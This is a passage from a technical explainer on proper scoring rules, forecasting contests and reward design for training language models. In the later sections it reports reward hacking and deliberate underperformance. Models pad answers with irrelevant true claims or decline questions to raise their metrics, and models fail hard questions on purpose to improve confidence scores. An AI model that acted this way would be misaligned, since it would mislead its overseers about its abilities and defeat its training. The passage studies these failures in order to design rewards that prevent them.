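Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants do best to report close to their beliefs if they are closely matched and each is unsure enough about the other's answers. This is because the chance of winning then changes almost linearly with a contestant's total score over the range that one question can affect. The gap between the best report and the contestant's belief shrinks as questions are added, but only while the match stays close, and a fixed difference in skill eventually puts one contestant far ahead. With more than two strong contestants, each has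 to beat the best of the others, and Monroe and colleagues expect this to cause exaggeration to return. They suggest that organisers reveal less on the leaderboard, so that fewer contestants know they are far ahead or behind.

### Why no fixed rule is strictly honest

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule for choosing the winner can make honesty strictly best. A deterministic rule always picks the same winner from the same answers and outcomes.

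The proof is a counting argument. If the rivals' answers are fixed and there is a single yes-or-no question, any report a contestant might give wins in one of four sets of circumstances: always, never, only if the event happens, or only if it doesn't. Among any five different reports, at least two must win in the same circumstances. A contestant whose belief equals one of those two has the same chance of winning by giving the other. With m questions, there are 2ᵐ possible patterns of outcomes and 2 to the power 2ᵐ possible sets of winning patterns. Since that number is finite and there are infinitely many possible reports, some different reports must still win in the same circumstances.

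The theorem rules out a strict preference for honesty, but it doesn't show that entrants gain by lying. For example, a contest that always gave the prize to the oldest entrant would give nobody a reason either to lie or to be honest. Examples like Ada's are needed to show that picking the highest total rewards lying.

The proof also requires a finite number of outcomes. In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) consider an organiser who could score answers against the true probability of each event instead of a 0 or a 1. If the questions are independent and contestants' errors are symmetric around the truth, as in a bell curve, then choosing the contestant with the smallest total error makes honesty an equilibrium, meaning that each contestant does best to be honest if the others are. On this account, luck in the outcomes creates the incentive to exaggerate, because exaggerating is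 a way of betting on that luck.

No organiser can observe those probabilities, so Srinivasan and colleagues propose scoring each contestant against the average answer of the most accurate other contestants. They prove that contestants will answer honestly only for the ideal version, which uses the probabilities themselves. A shared cause behind the questions would also undermine the practical version. If some contestants answer 0.9 on all ten linked questions and others answer 0.1, the most accurate group will be whichever one guessed the hidden event correctly, and the organiser will score contestants against that group's answers.

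### Drawing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues instead give up determinism. Their Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF) uses scores between 0 and 1, such as the Brier score plus one. For a single question with n contestants, it gives contestant i the prize with probability

fᵢ = 1/n + (1/n) · (Sᵢ − average score of the other n − 1 contestants),

where Sᵢ is contestant i's score. Everyone starts with an equal chance, which then moves up or down according to how the contestant compares with the rest. The differences from the others' averages cancel across contestants, so the probabilities add to one. The lowest possible value is 1/n − 1/n, so none is negative.

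The contestant can't change the subtracted average, so the report that maximises the expected score also maximises the chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues took the idea of subtracting the others' average from Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004), which used it for payments. With Ben at 0.9, Ada estimates her chance of winning at 50.5% if she honestly reports 0.8 and 49.4% if she reports 0.95.

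Dividing by the sum of the scores instead would reweight the outcomes. Suppose a contestant believes an event has a 50% chance of happening and faces one rival who reports 1. If the event doesn't happen, the rival scores 0, so the contestant is certain to win whatever it reported. Its report matters only if the event happens, so it has a reason to report a high number.

| Belief 0.5, one rival who reports 1 | Chance of winning if honest | Chance of winning after reporting 0.8 |
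|---|---|---|
| Score divided by the sum of scores | 71.4% | 74.5% |
| ELF | 62.5% | 58.0% |

Scaling a contestant's score by a number based on rivals' reports is risky for the same reason. The scaling does no harm if those reports are unrelated to the outcome, but rivals usually know something, so their reports tend to be higher when the event happens. Witkowski and colleagues work through one such scheme from earlier research, in which even the best informed of four contestants, who believes the event has a probability of 0.8, does best to report 0.84.

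For several questions, ELF averages the probabilities fᵢ over the questions and draws one winner. This is equivalent to picking one question at random and running the lottery on it. Honesty is strictly best under any correlation, as with a plain sum of scores, and risk aversion doesn't matter, as in the binarized scoring rule. In the hidden-event example, the contestant who answers 0.9 against nine honest rivals wins 8.4% of the time under ELF, but would win 10% of the time by answering honestly.

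ELF's drawback is that it often chooses the wrong person. A contestant's own score is at most 1 and the others' average is at least 0, so with n contestants nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. A perfect forecaster among 99 people who are always wrong would win 2% of the time. When scores are closer together, the chances are almost equal. For example, one honest contestant facing nine who answer 0.9 to every question wins 11.6% of the time.

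More accurate contestants always have a better chance of winning than less accurate ones. For one question and two contestants, Witkowski and colleagues show that no other honest rule does better among those that treat contestants alike, respond smoothly to their reports, and never favour the less accurate of the two. They also show that no honest rule that is smooth and treats contestants alike can rank forecasters correctly by the log score, because that score has no lower bound.

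### One lottery per question

Adding questions doesn't raise the 2/n ceiling, because ELF still holds only one draw. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second mechanism, I-ELF (the I stands for independent events), which runs a separate lottery on every question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. A better forecaster has a slightly better chance in each lottery, so over enough independent questions the better forecaster almost always wins the prize.

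Each contestant must believe that the questions are independent, meaning that one question's outcome and the rivals' answers to it give no information about the other questions. A better expected score on one question then raises the chance of winning that question's lottery and leaves the other lotteries unchanged. An extra lottery win never lowers the chance of taking the prize and sometimes decides it, so honesty is strictly best. The organiser must also hold back the draws until every forecast is in.

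In the hidden-event example, the questions are not independent, and adding more of them brings back the incentive to exaggerate that ELF removed. If the hidden event occurs, a contestant who answers 0.9 throughout wins 11.6% of the lotteries on average, while each of nine honest rivals wins 9.8%. With ten thousand such questions, that lead wins the prize almost every time. If the hidden event doesn't occur, the exaggerator wins only 5.2% of the lotteries and loses the contest. Overall, the exaggerator wins the prize about half the time, compared with 10% for answering honestly.

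### When the questions are copies

When the questions' outcomes are correlated strongly enough, no contest can identify the best forecaster, even if everyone is honest. Witkowski and colleagues prove this for questions that are exact copies, so that all resolve yes or all resolve no. In their proof, one contestant answers 0.4 on every question, the other answers 0.6, and the true probability is one of these two numbers.

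The organiser sees only "all yes" or "all no". Let a be the chance that the contest picks the 0.4 forecaster after "all no", and b the chance that it picks the 0.4 forecaster after "all yes". If the truth is 0.4, the contest picks the right person with probability 0.6a + 0.4b. If the truth is 0.6, it picks the right person with probability 0.4(1 − a) + 0.6(1 − b). These probabilities add up to 1 + 0.2(a − b), which is at most 1.2. So in at least one of the two cases, the contest picks the right person no more than 60% of the time, however many questions there are.

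An organiser of the hidden-event contest faces a similar limit. They could learn from many questions whether the hidden event happened, but not whether it had even odds beforehand, which they would need to know to recognise 0.5 as the honest forecast and 0.9 as a lucky one.

### Nearly honest contests with fewer questions

Even when the questions are independent, I-ELF needs many of them. With n contestants, a perfect forecaster wins each lottery with probability 2/n and each hopeless one wins with probability just under 1/n, and in a large field some hopeless contestant will probably get lucky. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, proved that the number of questions must grow roughly in proportion to n log n, and that a contest that is only approximately honest can work with a number proportional to log n.

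Their main example picks contestant i with probability

exp(η·Tᵢ) / [exp(η·T₁) + … + exp(η·Tₙ)],

where T is the total score and η is a small positive number that the organiser chooses. A very large η would almost always pick the highest total, and η = 0 would pick at random. One question changes any total by at most one point. When η is small, a contestant's chance of winning is therefore almost a straight line in the score on any single question, as condition 1 requires. Frongillo and colleagues prove that for η below 1/4, any answer more than 4η away from the belief is a mistake whatever the rivals do. Adding suitable random noise to the totals and then picking the highest works in much the same way.

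The table uses their formulas to compare the two approaches. It shows how many independent questions are enough to pick, with 90% probability, a contestant whose average squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best contestant's. With these targets, η is 0.0025 in the approximately honest contest, which keeps contestants' answers within 0.01 of their beliefs.

| Contestants | Highest total, if everyone were honest | I-ELF | Approximately honest contest |
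|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 26,000 | 106,000 |
| 100 | 1,400 | 410,000 | 152,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,800 | 5.3 million | 198,000 |

The proofs guarantee that these numbers of questions are enough, but the real requirements may be far smaller. The guaranteed number is lower for the approximately honest contest than for I-ELF only when there are at least about forty contestants. Both guarantees require many more questions than a human tournament could pose, although a machine-learning contest with a large test set might have enough.

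The approximately honest contest also assumes that the questions are independent. With ten thousand questions that share the hidden cause and η still at 0.0025, a contestant who answers 0.9 to every question wins about 43% of the time against nine honest rivals. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* extends the guarantee to cases where each question depends strongly on at most b questions, as local elections in the same state might. The organiser must then reduce η by a factor proportional to b and use about b² times as many questions.

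That extension applies only when questions have very little correlation with those outside their group. At the accuracy level in the table, knowing the outcomes of all the outside questions must change a question's probability by less than half a percentage point. In the hidden-event example, knowing the other outcomes can change it by 40 points. A single factor that affects every question, such as a recession or a national swing in an election, can easily push the correlation past this limit.

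Srinivasan and colleagues know of no meaningful competition that has used I-ELF or the approximately honest contest. They attribute this partly to the randomness, which would sometimes require an organiser to give the prize to someone who didn't have the best score.

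## Effort across questions, and the choice of which to answer

In the contests above, every contestant answered the same fixed list of questions and already had a belief about each. Outside contests, forecasters can often skip questions, which breaks condition 3. They also decide how hard to work on each one, which breaks condition 5.

### Optional questions

Suppose an answerer receives the sum of its Brier scores and may skip any question. If it honestly reports its belief p, its expected score on that question is −p(1 − p), which is negative unless it is certain. A skipped question scores zero, so an answerer that is never certain maximizes its expected total by skipping every question.

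The grader could add a bonus of 0.25 per answer, so that an answer of 0.5 always scores exactly zero. The expected score of an honest answer is then

0.25 − p(1 − p) = (p − 0.5)².

Under this scoring, answering never lowers the expected score, but easy questions add the most to it. A belief of 0.99 adds about 0.24 and a belief of 0.6 adds 0.01. An answerer can also create easy questions. In a race between 100 evenly matched horses, someone who knows nothing about racing can answer 0.01 to "will this horse win?" for each horse and expect about 24 points.

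Averaging the scores has the opposite fault. With beliefs of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.6, the expected Brier losses are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.24, and their average is 0.11. Dropping the hardest question lowers the average to 0.05, and dropping the middle one as well lowers it to 0.01. Answering another question lowers the average only if its expected loss is below the current average, so the answerer does best by answering only the easiest one.

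Under all of these schemes, an answerer still does best by being honest on any question it answers. But two answerers' scores are no longer comparable, because they may have chosen different questions.

### Paying for improvement on a reference forecast

The grader can fix this by publishing a reference forecast b for each question, such as a historical frequency, and subtracting its score from the answerer's. With the Brier score, an answer of q then earns

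(x − b)² − (x − q)².

The expected loss from stating q is p(1 − p) + (p − q)², and the reference's expected loss has the same form with b in place of q. The p(1 − p) terms cancel, which leaves an expected payment of

(p − b)² − (p − q)².

An honest answer makes the second term zero and earns (p − b)². Repeating the reference and skipping the question both earn nothing, so an optional question becomes a compulsory one with b as the default answer. The bonus of 0.25 is the special case where b is always 0.5, which is a poor reference for a horse race. If b is 0.01 instead, the person who knows nothing about racing expects to earn nothing.

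The method works for any proper rule. In Savage's picture of a convex curve and its tangents, the expected reward for an honest answer is the curve's height at p above its tangent at b. For the log score, this height is p·ln(p/b) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − b)).

The grader has to use either the total score or the total divided by the number of questions on offer. Dividing by the number answered would again encourage the answerer to keep only its best question. The reference also has to be public. Suppose the answerer believes 0.6, while a better-informed hidden reference is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. The reference's expected loss is 0.15 and the answerer's is 0.24, so answering lowers its score by 0.09 on average and the answerer should stay silent. If it could see the reference, it could update its belief or at least copy the number.

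If the reference b is chosen carelessly, answerers will again earn easy points by looking for the questions where b is most obviously wrong. This is useful if the grader wants those errors corrected, but wasteful if they are just out-of-date numbers that everyone knows how to fix.

### Long answers

A language model that writes a biography chooses which questions to answer, since each claim in the text is an answer that a grader can check. Several recent training methods use a second model to split an answer into individual claims and compare each with search results. The simplest reward is precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports.

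Precision is an average, so it encourages a model to leave out hard claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov et al., 2025) found that a model trained only for factuality learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. The paper points out that one correct fact and fifty correct facts have the same precision, but one is far easier to produce.

The reward used by Chen and colleagues contains a slightly different term, F/(N + 1), where F is the number of supported claims and N is the total number of claims. The added 1 prevents division by zero, but it also rewards adding correct claims. One correct claim scores 0.5 and ten score 0.91. An extra claim raises the expected reward whenever its chance of being right exceeds the current value of F/(N + 1), so a claim that is certain to be right always raises it, whether or not it answers the question. When the researchers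 asked one of their early models "Who is Leon Wildes?", it identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

They measured the effect by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with different parts of the reward. The last column gives the share of answers that GPT-4o, as judge, preferred to those of the model before this training.

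| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| F/(N + 1) | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| F/(N + 1) plus a small reward for more supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| F/(N + 1) plus a bonus for beating the untrained model's answer | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The third row has the best factuality figures but the worst answers, because the model padded them with true but less relevant general statements. The bonus in the last row resembles a reference forecast, since it depends on how the answer compares with one the model could already give. Unlike the Brier version, the bonus is the same size for a narrow win as for a large one.

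Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained models with Chen and colleagues' reward formula and four other published methods. About two fifths of the long answers contained true but irrelevant claims, and answers with more of these claims earned a higher reward from the formula. However, the relevance filter removed about 1.4 supported claims per biography from the untrained model's answers and 1.1 from the formula-trained model's. The formula therefore rewards filler, but training with it did not produce more filler in this run, which was much shorter than the original.

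Another of the five methods, KnowRL, trains on short questions and gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. On these points alone, attempting an answer has a higher expected score than declining only when the chance of being right is above two thirds. Amatya and colleagues found that the released KnowRL model declined most questions in SimpleQA, a test of hard factual questions. Its published score rose mainly because the metric leaves refusals out of the denominator. The choice of denominator also matters for a third method, FAITH. A model trained with it often gave one-word answers to long-form prompts, and its precision on one set of instructions was 10% if answers without any claims counted as zero and 78% if they were excluded.

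An all-or-nothing reward discourages detail even more. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the factual reward only if every claim in the answer is supported. An answer with twenty independent claims, each 95% likely to be supported, would earn that reward 36% of the time. An evasive answer with no checkable claims is much safer, so the method also penalises answers with few claims compared with a baseline response.

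The grader can instead write the list of questions. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a reward for truthful claims with one for covering a fixed checklist of facts, so a model can't improve its coverage by switching to an easier subject. But the checklist contains only verified facts that the base model could already express, so the coverage reward gives no credit for learning anything else.

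*LoVeC* (2025) comes closer to the theory of scoring rules. Its model states a confidence for each statement in a long answer, and the reward is based on the log score. The log score is negative for any statement made with less than full confidence, so by itself it gives the model a reason to write less. The method also adds a reward for informativeness. Scoring each claim relative to a weaker model's forecast could partly replace that reward. If the weaker model gives a claim a probability of 0.99, asserting it with full confidence earns at most 0.0001 under the Brier version. If the weaker model gives it 0.4, a true claim can earn 0.36.

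A reference forecast could also help with copying. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) shows that models trained to stay faithful to source documents exploit the reward by copying from them, and that common defences only move the problem elsewhere. If the reference came from a model that had read the same documents, copied sentences would earn almost nothing. Relevance would still need a separate check, because an obscure fact about immigration law can be hard for the reference model to predict without helping to explain who Leon Wildes is.

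### Effort on badly measured questions

If every question is compulsory, the answerer still chooses how much work to put into each. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem for employees with several duties. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but curiosity and creative thinking poorly, so critics expected teachers to neglect those qualities to teach what the tests covered.

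In their model, a worker splits effort between two tasks and the employer can measure only the first. If the worker puts some effort into both, the best rate of pay for measured results is

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much work on one task makes the other more tiring. The denominator includes the worker's risk aversion r and the measurement noise σ². If C₁₂ is zero, the unmeasured task drops out of the formula. If C₁₂ is positive, the best rate is lower, and it can be zero or negative when the unmeasured task is valuable enough.

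Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case where a fixed wage is best even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. The result depends on their assumption that people do some work without incentive pay. The counterpart for a language model is whatever care it already takes because of its earlier training.

A similar problem arises with proper scores. Suppose an answerer has two units of reasoning to split between questions A and B, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. Each unit used on a question multiplies the chance of not finding its answer by 1/e, or about 0.37. Finding the answer lowers that question's expected Brier loss from 0.25 to zero, so an even split gives the lowest total expected loss.

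Suppose the grader records the wrong outcome for B a quarter of the time. Even with the correct answer to B, an answerer can be only 75% sure of what the grader will record, so its expected loss is 0.1875. Finding the answer therefore reduces its expected loss by 0.0625, a quarter of the gain on A.

| | Reasoning on A | Reasoning on B | Chance of finding A | Chance of finding B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
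| Both outcomes recorded correctly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 63% | 63% |
| B recorded wrongly 25% of the time | 1.69 | 0.31 | 82% | 26% |
| Same, with double weight on A | 2.00 | 0.00 | 86% | 0% |

In the last row, doubling the weight on A raises the chance of finding A's answer by only four percentage points, but the answerer stops thinking about B. Its reports are honest throughout, including the report of 0.5 on a question it has ignored.

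The grader can restore the even split by giving B four times the weight of A. If the record for B were no better than a coin toss, no weight would restore it. The grader could then protect B only by removing the reward for A, and would have to hope that the answerer still divides its reasoning sensibly. None of this applies if the model answers each question in a separate session, with a separate reasoning allowance and no penalty for using it.

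### Scoring only the most promising question

Adding up separate scores can also motivate too little work overall, especially when the total is capped, as a course grade is. Li and colleagues studied an answerer that does either all the work or none of it. Among proper scoring rules that keep the total between 0 and 1, they looked for the one under which doing the work raises the expected score the most.

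In the main example, n questions each have even odds, and doing the work reveals the answer to each one with probability 1/n. For a single question, the best rule gives a score of 1 for putting more than half the probability on the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Knowing the answer raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1. If the grader averages n such scores, the work raises the expected average by only 1/(2n), which is 0.05 for ten questions.

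Li and colleagues propose a "max-over-separate" rule. The grader uses the stated probabilities to work out which question has the highest expected score, and gives the answerer the score on that question alone. Finding any one answer then raises the expected score to 1. With ten questions, an answerer that does the work finds at least one answer 65% of the time, so the work raises its expected score by 0.33. An answerer that counts the work as equivalent to losing 0.1 from its score would do it under this rule but not under the average.

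It may seem that an answerer could gain by lying about which question is most promising. However, Savage's construction also works with a convex surface over several beliefs. If uᵢ(pᵢ) is the expected score of an honest answer on question i, the expected score under the new rule is

max(u₁(p₁), …, uₙ(pₙ)).

The maximum of convex functions is convex, so the rule is proper. In effect, the grader chooses a question on the answerer's behalf, and a false report can only make that choice worse. The rule violates condition 3 because the weight on each question depends on the answers. It can still be proper because the five conditions are sufficient for honesty but not necessary.

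The grader must use the stated probabilities to choose which question to score, before looking at the outcomes. If it scored whichever answer turned out best, an answerer given two copies of the same question could guarantee a perfect score by answering 1 to the first and 0 to the second.

Li and colleagues designed the rule for peer grading, where students check one another's work against a list of criteria. To stop students from collecting easy marks, the rule starts from the class average on each criterion. Suppose 80% of submissions satisfy a criterion. A student who repeats this figure has an expected score of 0.5. A student who is certain and correct scores 1 for reporting that a submission fails the criterion and 0.625 for reporting that it passes. Like a reference forecast, the class average makes the reward depend on reporting something the grader didn't already expect.

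For any distribution of beliefs that the work might produce, the best max-over-separate rule achieves at least one eighth of the largest possible incentive, and all of it if the distribution is symmetric. For averages of separate scores, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to n, but the gap between the two methods is small when the work usually succeeds. If the work reveals every answer for certain, both methods raise the expected score by 0.5.

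Scoring only one question, drawn at random, prevents some kinds of hedging, but the expected score is the same as the average over all the questions, so the answerer has just as little reason to work.

The max-over-separate rule is only weakly proper, so an answerer loses nothing by giving careless answers to questions that the grader won't choose. Mixing in a small share of an ordinary Brier score makes the rule strictly proper, but the added incentive is small. In training, the rule would also waste data, because a set of ten questions would provide feedback on only one.

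### When each question needs its own work

If the answerer can work on the questions one at a time, the max-over-separate rule gives it a reason to stop as soon as it finds one answer. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) therefore lets questions differ in how much effort they take and how likely that effort is to reveal the answer. The grader wants the answerer to work on the most valuable set of questions possible, again with a total score between 0 and 1.

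Hartline and colleagues study two kinds of rule. One is the truncated sum, which adds up separate scores, shifts the total by a constant and cuts it off at 0 and at the maximum. The cut-offs break condition 1, but they choose the scores so that the total rarely reaches a cut-off and the rule stays proper. The truncated sum suits questions where the effort required is small compared with its chance of success.

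The other kind, a threshold rule, gives the full score for a required number of correct answers and zero if any answer is wrong. An answerer that admits to knowing too few answers gets a score equal to its chance of guessing the missing ones correctly, so it has no reason to guess. Suppose there are ten questions, a guess on each has a 50% chance of being right, and working on a question always reveals the answer but takes 0.08 off the answerer's net score. If the grader averages separate scores, each answer found adds at most 0.05, so the answerer does no work. If the grader requires all ten answers, working on every question gives a net score of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and skipping just one gives a negative net score, so the answerer works on all ten.

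The same all-or-nothing principle encourages evasive biographies, but here it motivates work because the grader has fixed the list of questions, so an answer that leaves one out is incomplete.

Hartline and colleagues prove that the better of the two kinds of rule always achieves at least 1/1,091 of the best possible value, or 1/561 if the answerer works on the questions one after another. These guarantees are far too loose to predict how well a rule would do in practice, but they don't get worse as the number of questions grows. Finding the exact best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

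A threshold rule also requires the grader to know roughly how often work succeeds. If work in the ten-question example reveals each answer only 90% of the time, the expected payment for working on all ten falls to 0.60, below the cost of 0.80, and the answerer goes back to doing nothing. Lowering the requirement to eight answers raises the expected payment to 0.96, which makes working on all ten worthwhile again if the answerer must commit to the work in advance. If it can work through the list in order, it will stop at the eighth answer it finds.

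## Questions about the model's own answers

Graders often ask a model to solve a problem and then to state how likely its solution is to be right. The solution determines what the second question is about, which breaks condition 3. The model can make the second question trivial by deliberately giving a wrong solution.

A model graded only by a Brier score on its stated confidence can score higher by writing nonsense than by trying to answer. If its best attempt has a 0.6 chance of being right and it reports 0.6, its expected score is −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24. If it writes nonsense and reports 0, it is certain to score 0, the highest possible Brier score. Nonsense scores better for any chance of success p between 0 and 1, because an honest attempt has an expected score of −p(1 − p). The stated confidence is honest either way, but the solution is worse. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this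 behavior in training and call it confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

Remedies from the earlier sections don't help. A bonus of 0.25 per answer raises the scores for an honest attempt and for nonsense equally. If the grader awards chances of a prize, an honest attempt wins 76% of the time and nonsense always wins. Subtracting the score of a reference forecast of 0.6 makes the problem worse, because an honest attempt then scores 0 on average and nonsense scores 0.36.

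### Paying for correct solutions as well

The grader can add a reward of 1 for a correct solution and give the Brier score a weight of k. With an honest confidence, the expected reward is

p − k·p(1 − p).

The slope of this expression is 1 − k + 2kp. It is lowest at p = 0, where it equals 1 − k, so the expected reward rises with p everywhere only if k is at most 1. At k = 2 the expression becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. Failing on purpose earns 0, so a model with a 0.4 chance of success does better to fail, because an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.08. For any k above 1, failing on purpose has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt when p is below 1 − 1/k.

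A model trained this way would still do its best on easy questions, which makes the problem hard to spot. Suppose half the questions have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.4. Honest attempts give 65% accuracy and an average Brier loss of 0.165. If the model fails the hard half on purpose, accuracy falls to 45%, but the Brier loss falls to 0.045, which would look like a large improvement to anyone watching only the Brier loss. Tan and colleagues point out that overall accuracy can even rise during training while the model fails hard questions on purpose, if it is getting better at the questions it still attempts.

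Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proved that the version with k = 1 gives the right incentives for both parts of the answer. Whatever solution the model gives, an honest confidence maximises its expected reward, and among solutions with honest confidences, the one most likely to be right earns the most. Their theorem also covers other proper scores. If a correct solution earns λ and S(q, x) is the score on the confidence, the condition is

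λ + S(p, 1) ≥ S(p, 0) for every p.

Raising p slightly turns some failures into successes, and each of these then earns the reward for a right answer instead of the reward for a wrong one. The best confidence also shifts a little, but a small change from an honest report barely affects the expected score. The expected reward therefore rises with p as long as a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every honest confidence. For the Brier score, the difference between the two rewards is λ − 1 + 2p, so λ = 1 is the smallest value that keeps the difference from being negative at any p.

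The k = 1 reward is also a reference-forecast payment. Since x is 0 or 1, x equals x², so the reward x − (x − q)² equals (x − 0)² − (x − q)². This rewards the model for improving on a forecast that its solution is certainly wrong. Any higher reference b gives the model some reason to fail, because the expected payment, (p − b)², falls as p rises from 0 to b.

### Why the log score needs a floor

For the log score, the condition becomes ln((1 − p)/p) ≤ λ. The left side grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed reward is large enough for every question. With λ = 1, an honest attempt is worse than failing on purpose whenever p is below about 0.65. Raising λ to 5.3 lowers that threshold to about 0.013.

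Clipping the confidence solves this. If the grader treats every confidence below ε as ε, the left side can't exceed ln((1 − ε)/ε). With ε at 0.001, the floor that Turtel and colleagues used for forecasts, the reward for a correct solution must be at least 6.9. If that reward is 1, the weight on the log score must be at most 0.145. Tan and colleagues pair a weight of 1/ln 202, about 0.19, with a floor of 1/203, which meets the condition exactly. They found a similar truncated log score in a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill.

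Tan and colleagues also give a general test for schemes in which the reward for being right can depend on the stated confidence c. Let f(c) be the total reward for a correct solution and g(c) the total reward for a wrong one. When honest confidence is optimal, the model never gains by failing on purpose if f never falls as c rises, g never rises, and f is at least as large as g as c approaches 0. For smooth schemes, these conditions are also necessary. Because f − g never falls as c rises, the grader only has to compare f and g near c = 0.

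A scoring scheme can therefore be safe even if its penalties are unlimited. The "Brier-log hybrid", which Tan and colleagues test, gives c for a correct solution and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong solution grows without limit as the confidence c approaches 1, but the scheme is safe because right and wrong solutions both score 0 at zero confidence. The ordinary log score fails because its penalty for *correct* solutions also grows without limit as confidence approaches 0.

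| Scheme | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward at p = 0.6 | Failing on purpose pays when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −(1 − c)² | −c² | −0.24 | below 1 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 0.36 | never |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | 0.12 | below 0.50 |
| Correctness plus log score | 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | −0.07 | below 0.65 |
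| Brier-log hybrid | c | c + ln(1 − c) | 0.23 | never |

### Confidence as a set of decisions to abstain

Another way to understand the safe schemes is through a quiz that lets the model abstain. A correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), so answering is worthwhile only if p is above t. (KnowRL's points, from the previous section, amount to such a quiz with t at two thirds.) If the same question appears in many quizzes, each with a different t, then stating a confidence of c amounts to answering in every quiz with t below c and abstaining in the rest.

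Adding up the results gives one reward for right solutions and another for wrong ones. The total is the Brier-log hybrid if the thresholds are spread evenly, and the k = 1 Brier reward if they are weighted in proportion to 1 − t, so that lower thresholds count for more. Building on work by Kalai and others and by Wu and others, Tan and colleagues prove that every safe scheme is a weighted sum of quizzes like these, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong solutions, with the amount for right ones at least as large. A model can already get 0 from any quiz by abstaining, so it gains nothing by deliberately getting its solution wrong.

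Safe schemes still differ in how they penalize honest mistakes about confidence. If the true chance is 0.6, stating 0.8 or 0.4 lowers the expected Brier reward by 0.04 either way. Under the hybrid, stating 0.8 lowers the expected reward by 0.077, and stating 0.4 lowers it by 0.038. Training that stops short of the optimum can leave a model biased towards the mistake with the smaller penalty.

Confidence scores also affect where a model puts its effort. The expected reward under the k = 1 scheme is p², where p is the chance of success. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone would add 0.1 either way. A model with a limited amount of reasoning to divide among many questions therefore has some reason to favour those it has nearly solved. All strictly proper confidence scores have this effect, because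 their expected-score curves are convex, but giving the confidence score a smaller weight, k, weakens it. With k = 0.2, the two gains are 0.086 and 0.114.

The developer can also keep the reward the same and change how it updates the model. Damani and colleagues describe a variant that applies the confidence reward only to the part of the text where the model assesses its solution and states a confidence. Updates from that reward then don't directly make deliberate errors more likely, though they can still affect the solution indirectly because the same parameters produce both parts of the text.

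### Which questions leave the first answer alone

Economists face the same problem when they ask people in experiments about their own choices. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, work out which questions an experimenter can reward without changing those choices. In their setup, a person picks an action a and earns u(a; θ), where θ is the unknown truth. The experimenter then asks for the expected value of some quantity X(a; θ), which can depend on the action. They assume the action can't change θ, which is false when answers influence events.

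They call a question incentivizable if some payment scheme achieves two things for every belief the person might hold. The actions that maximise total pay must be exactly those that were best in the original task, and the honest expectation must be the only report that maximises pay. They call a question aligned if it has the form

X(a; θ) = γ(a) · [u(a; θ) + d(θ)] + κ(a),

where γ(a) is not zero. An aligned question asks for the person's earnings, plus something that depends only on the truth. The experimenter may rescale and shift the result differently for each action, since this doesn't change what an honest report reveals. Questions with d(θ) alone inside the brackets also count as aligned. Every aligned question is incentivizable.

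"Is this answer correct?" is aligned when correctness is what the experimenter pays for. If a correct answer earns R and a wrong one earns nothing, the question is simply u/R. Pęski and Stewart pay for the reported chance r using a lottery devised by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, which works like Healy's list of 100 choices. A random number z between 0 and 1 takes the place of the row. If z is at most r, the person wins a prize if the answer is correct, and otherwise wins it with probability z. The overall chance of winning is

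r·p + (1 − r²)/2,

which is highest at r = p, where it equals (1 + p²)/2. An honest attempt with p = 0.6 wins 68% of the time and nonsense wins 50% of the time. This turns out to be the same rule as the k = 1 reward for language models. That reward has an expected value of 2rp − r², and halving it and adding one half gives the lottery's chance of winning.

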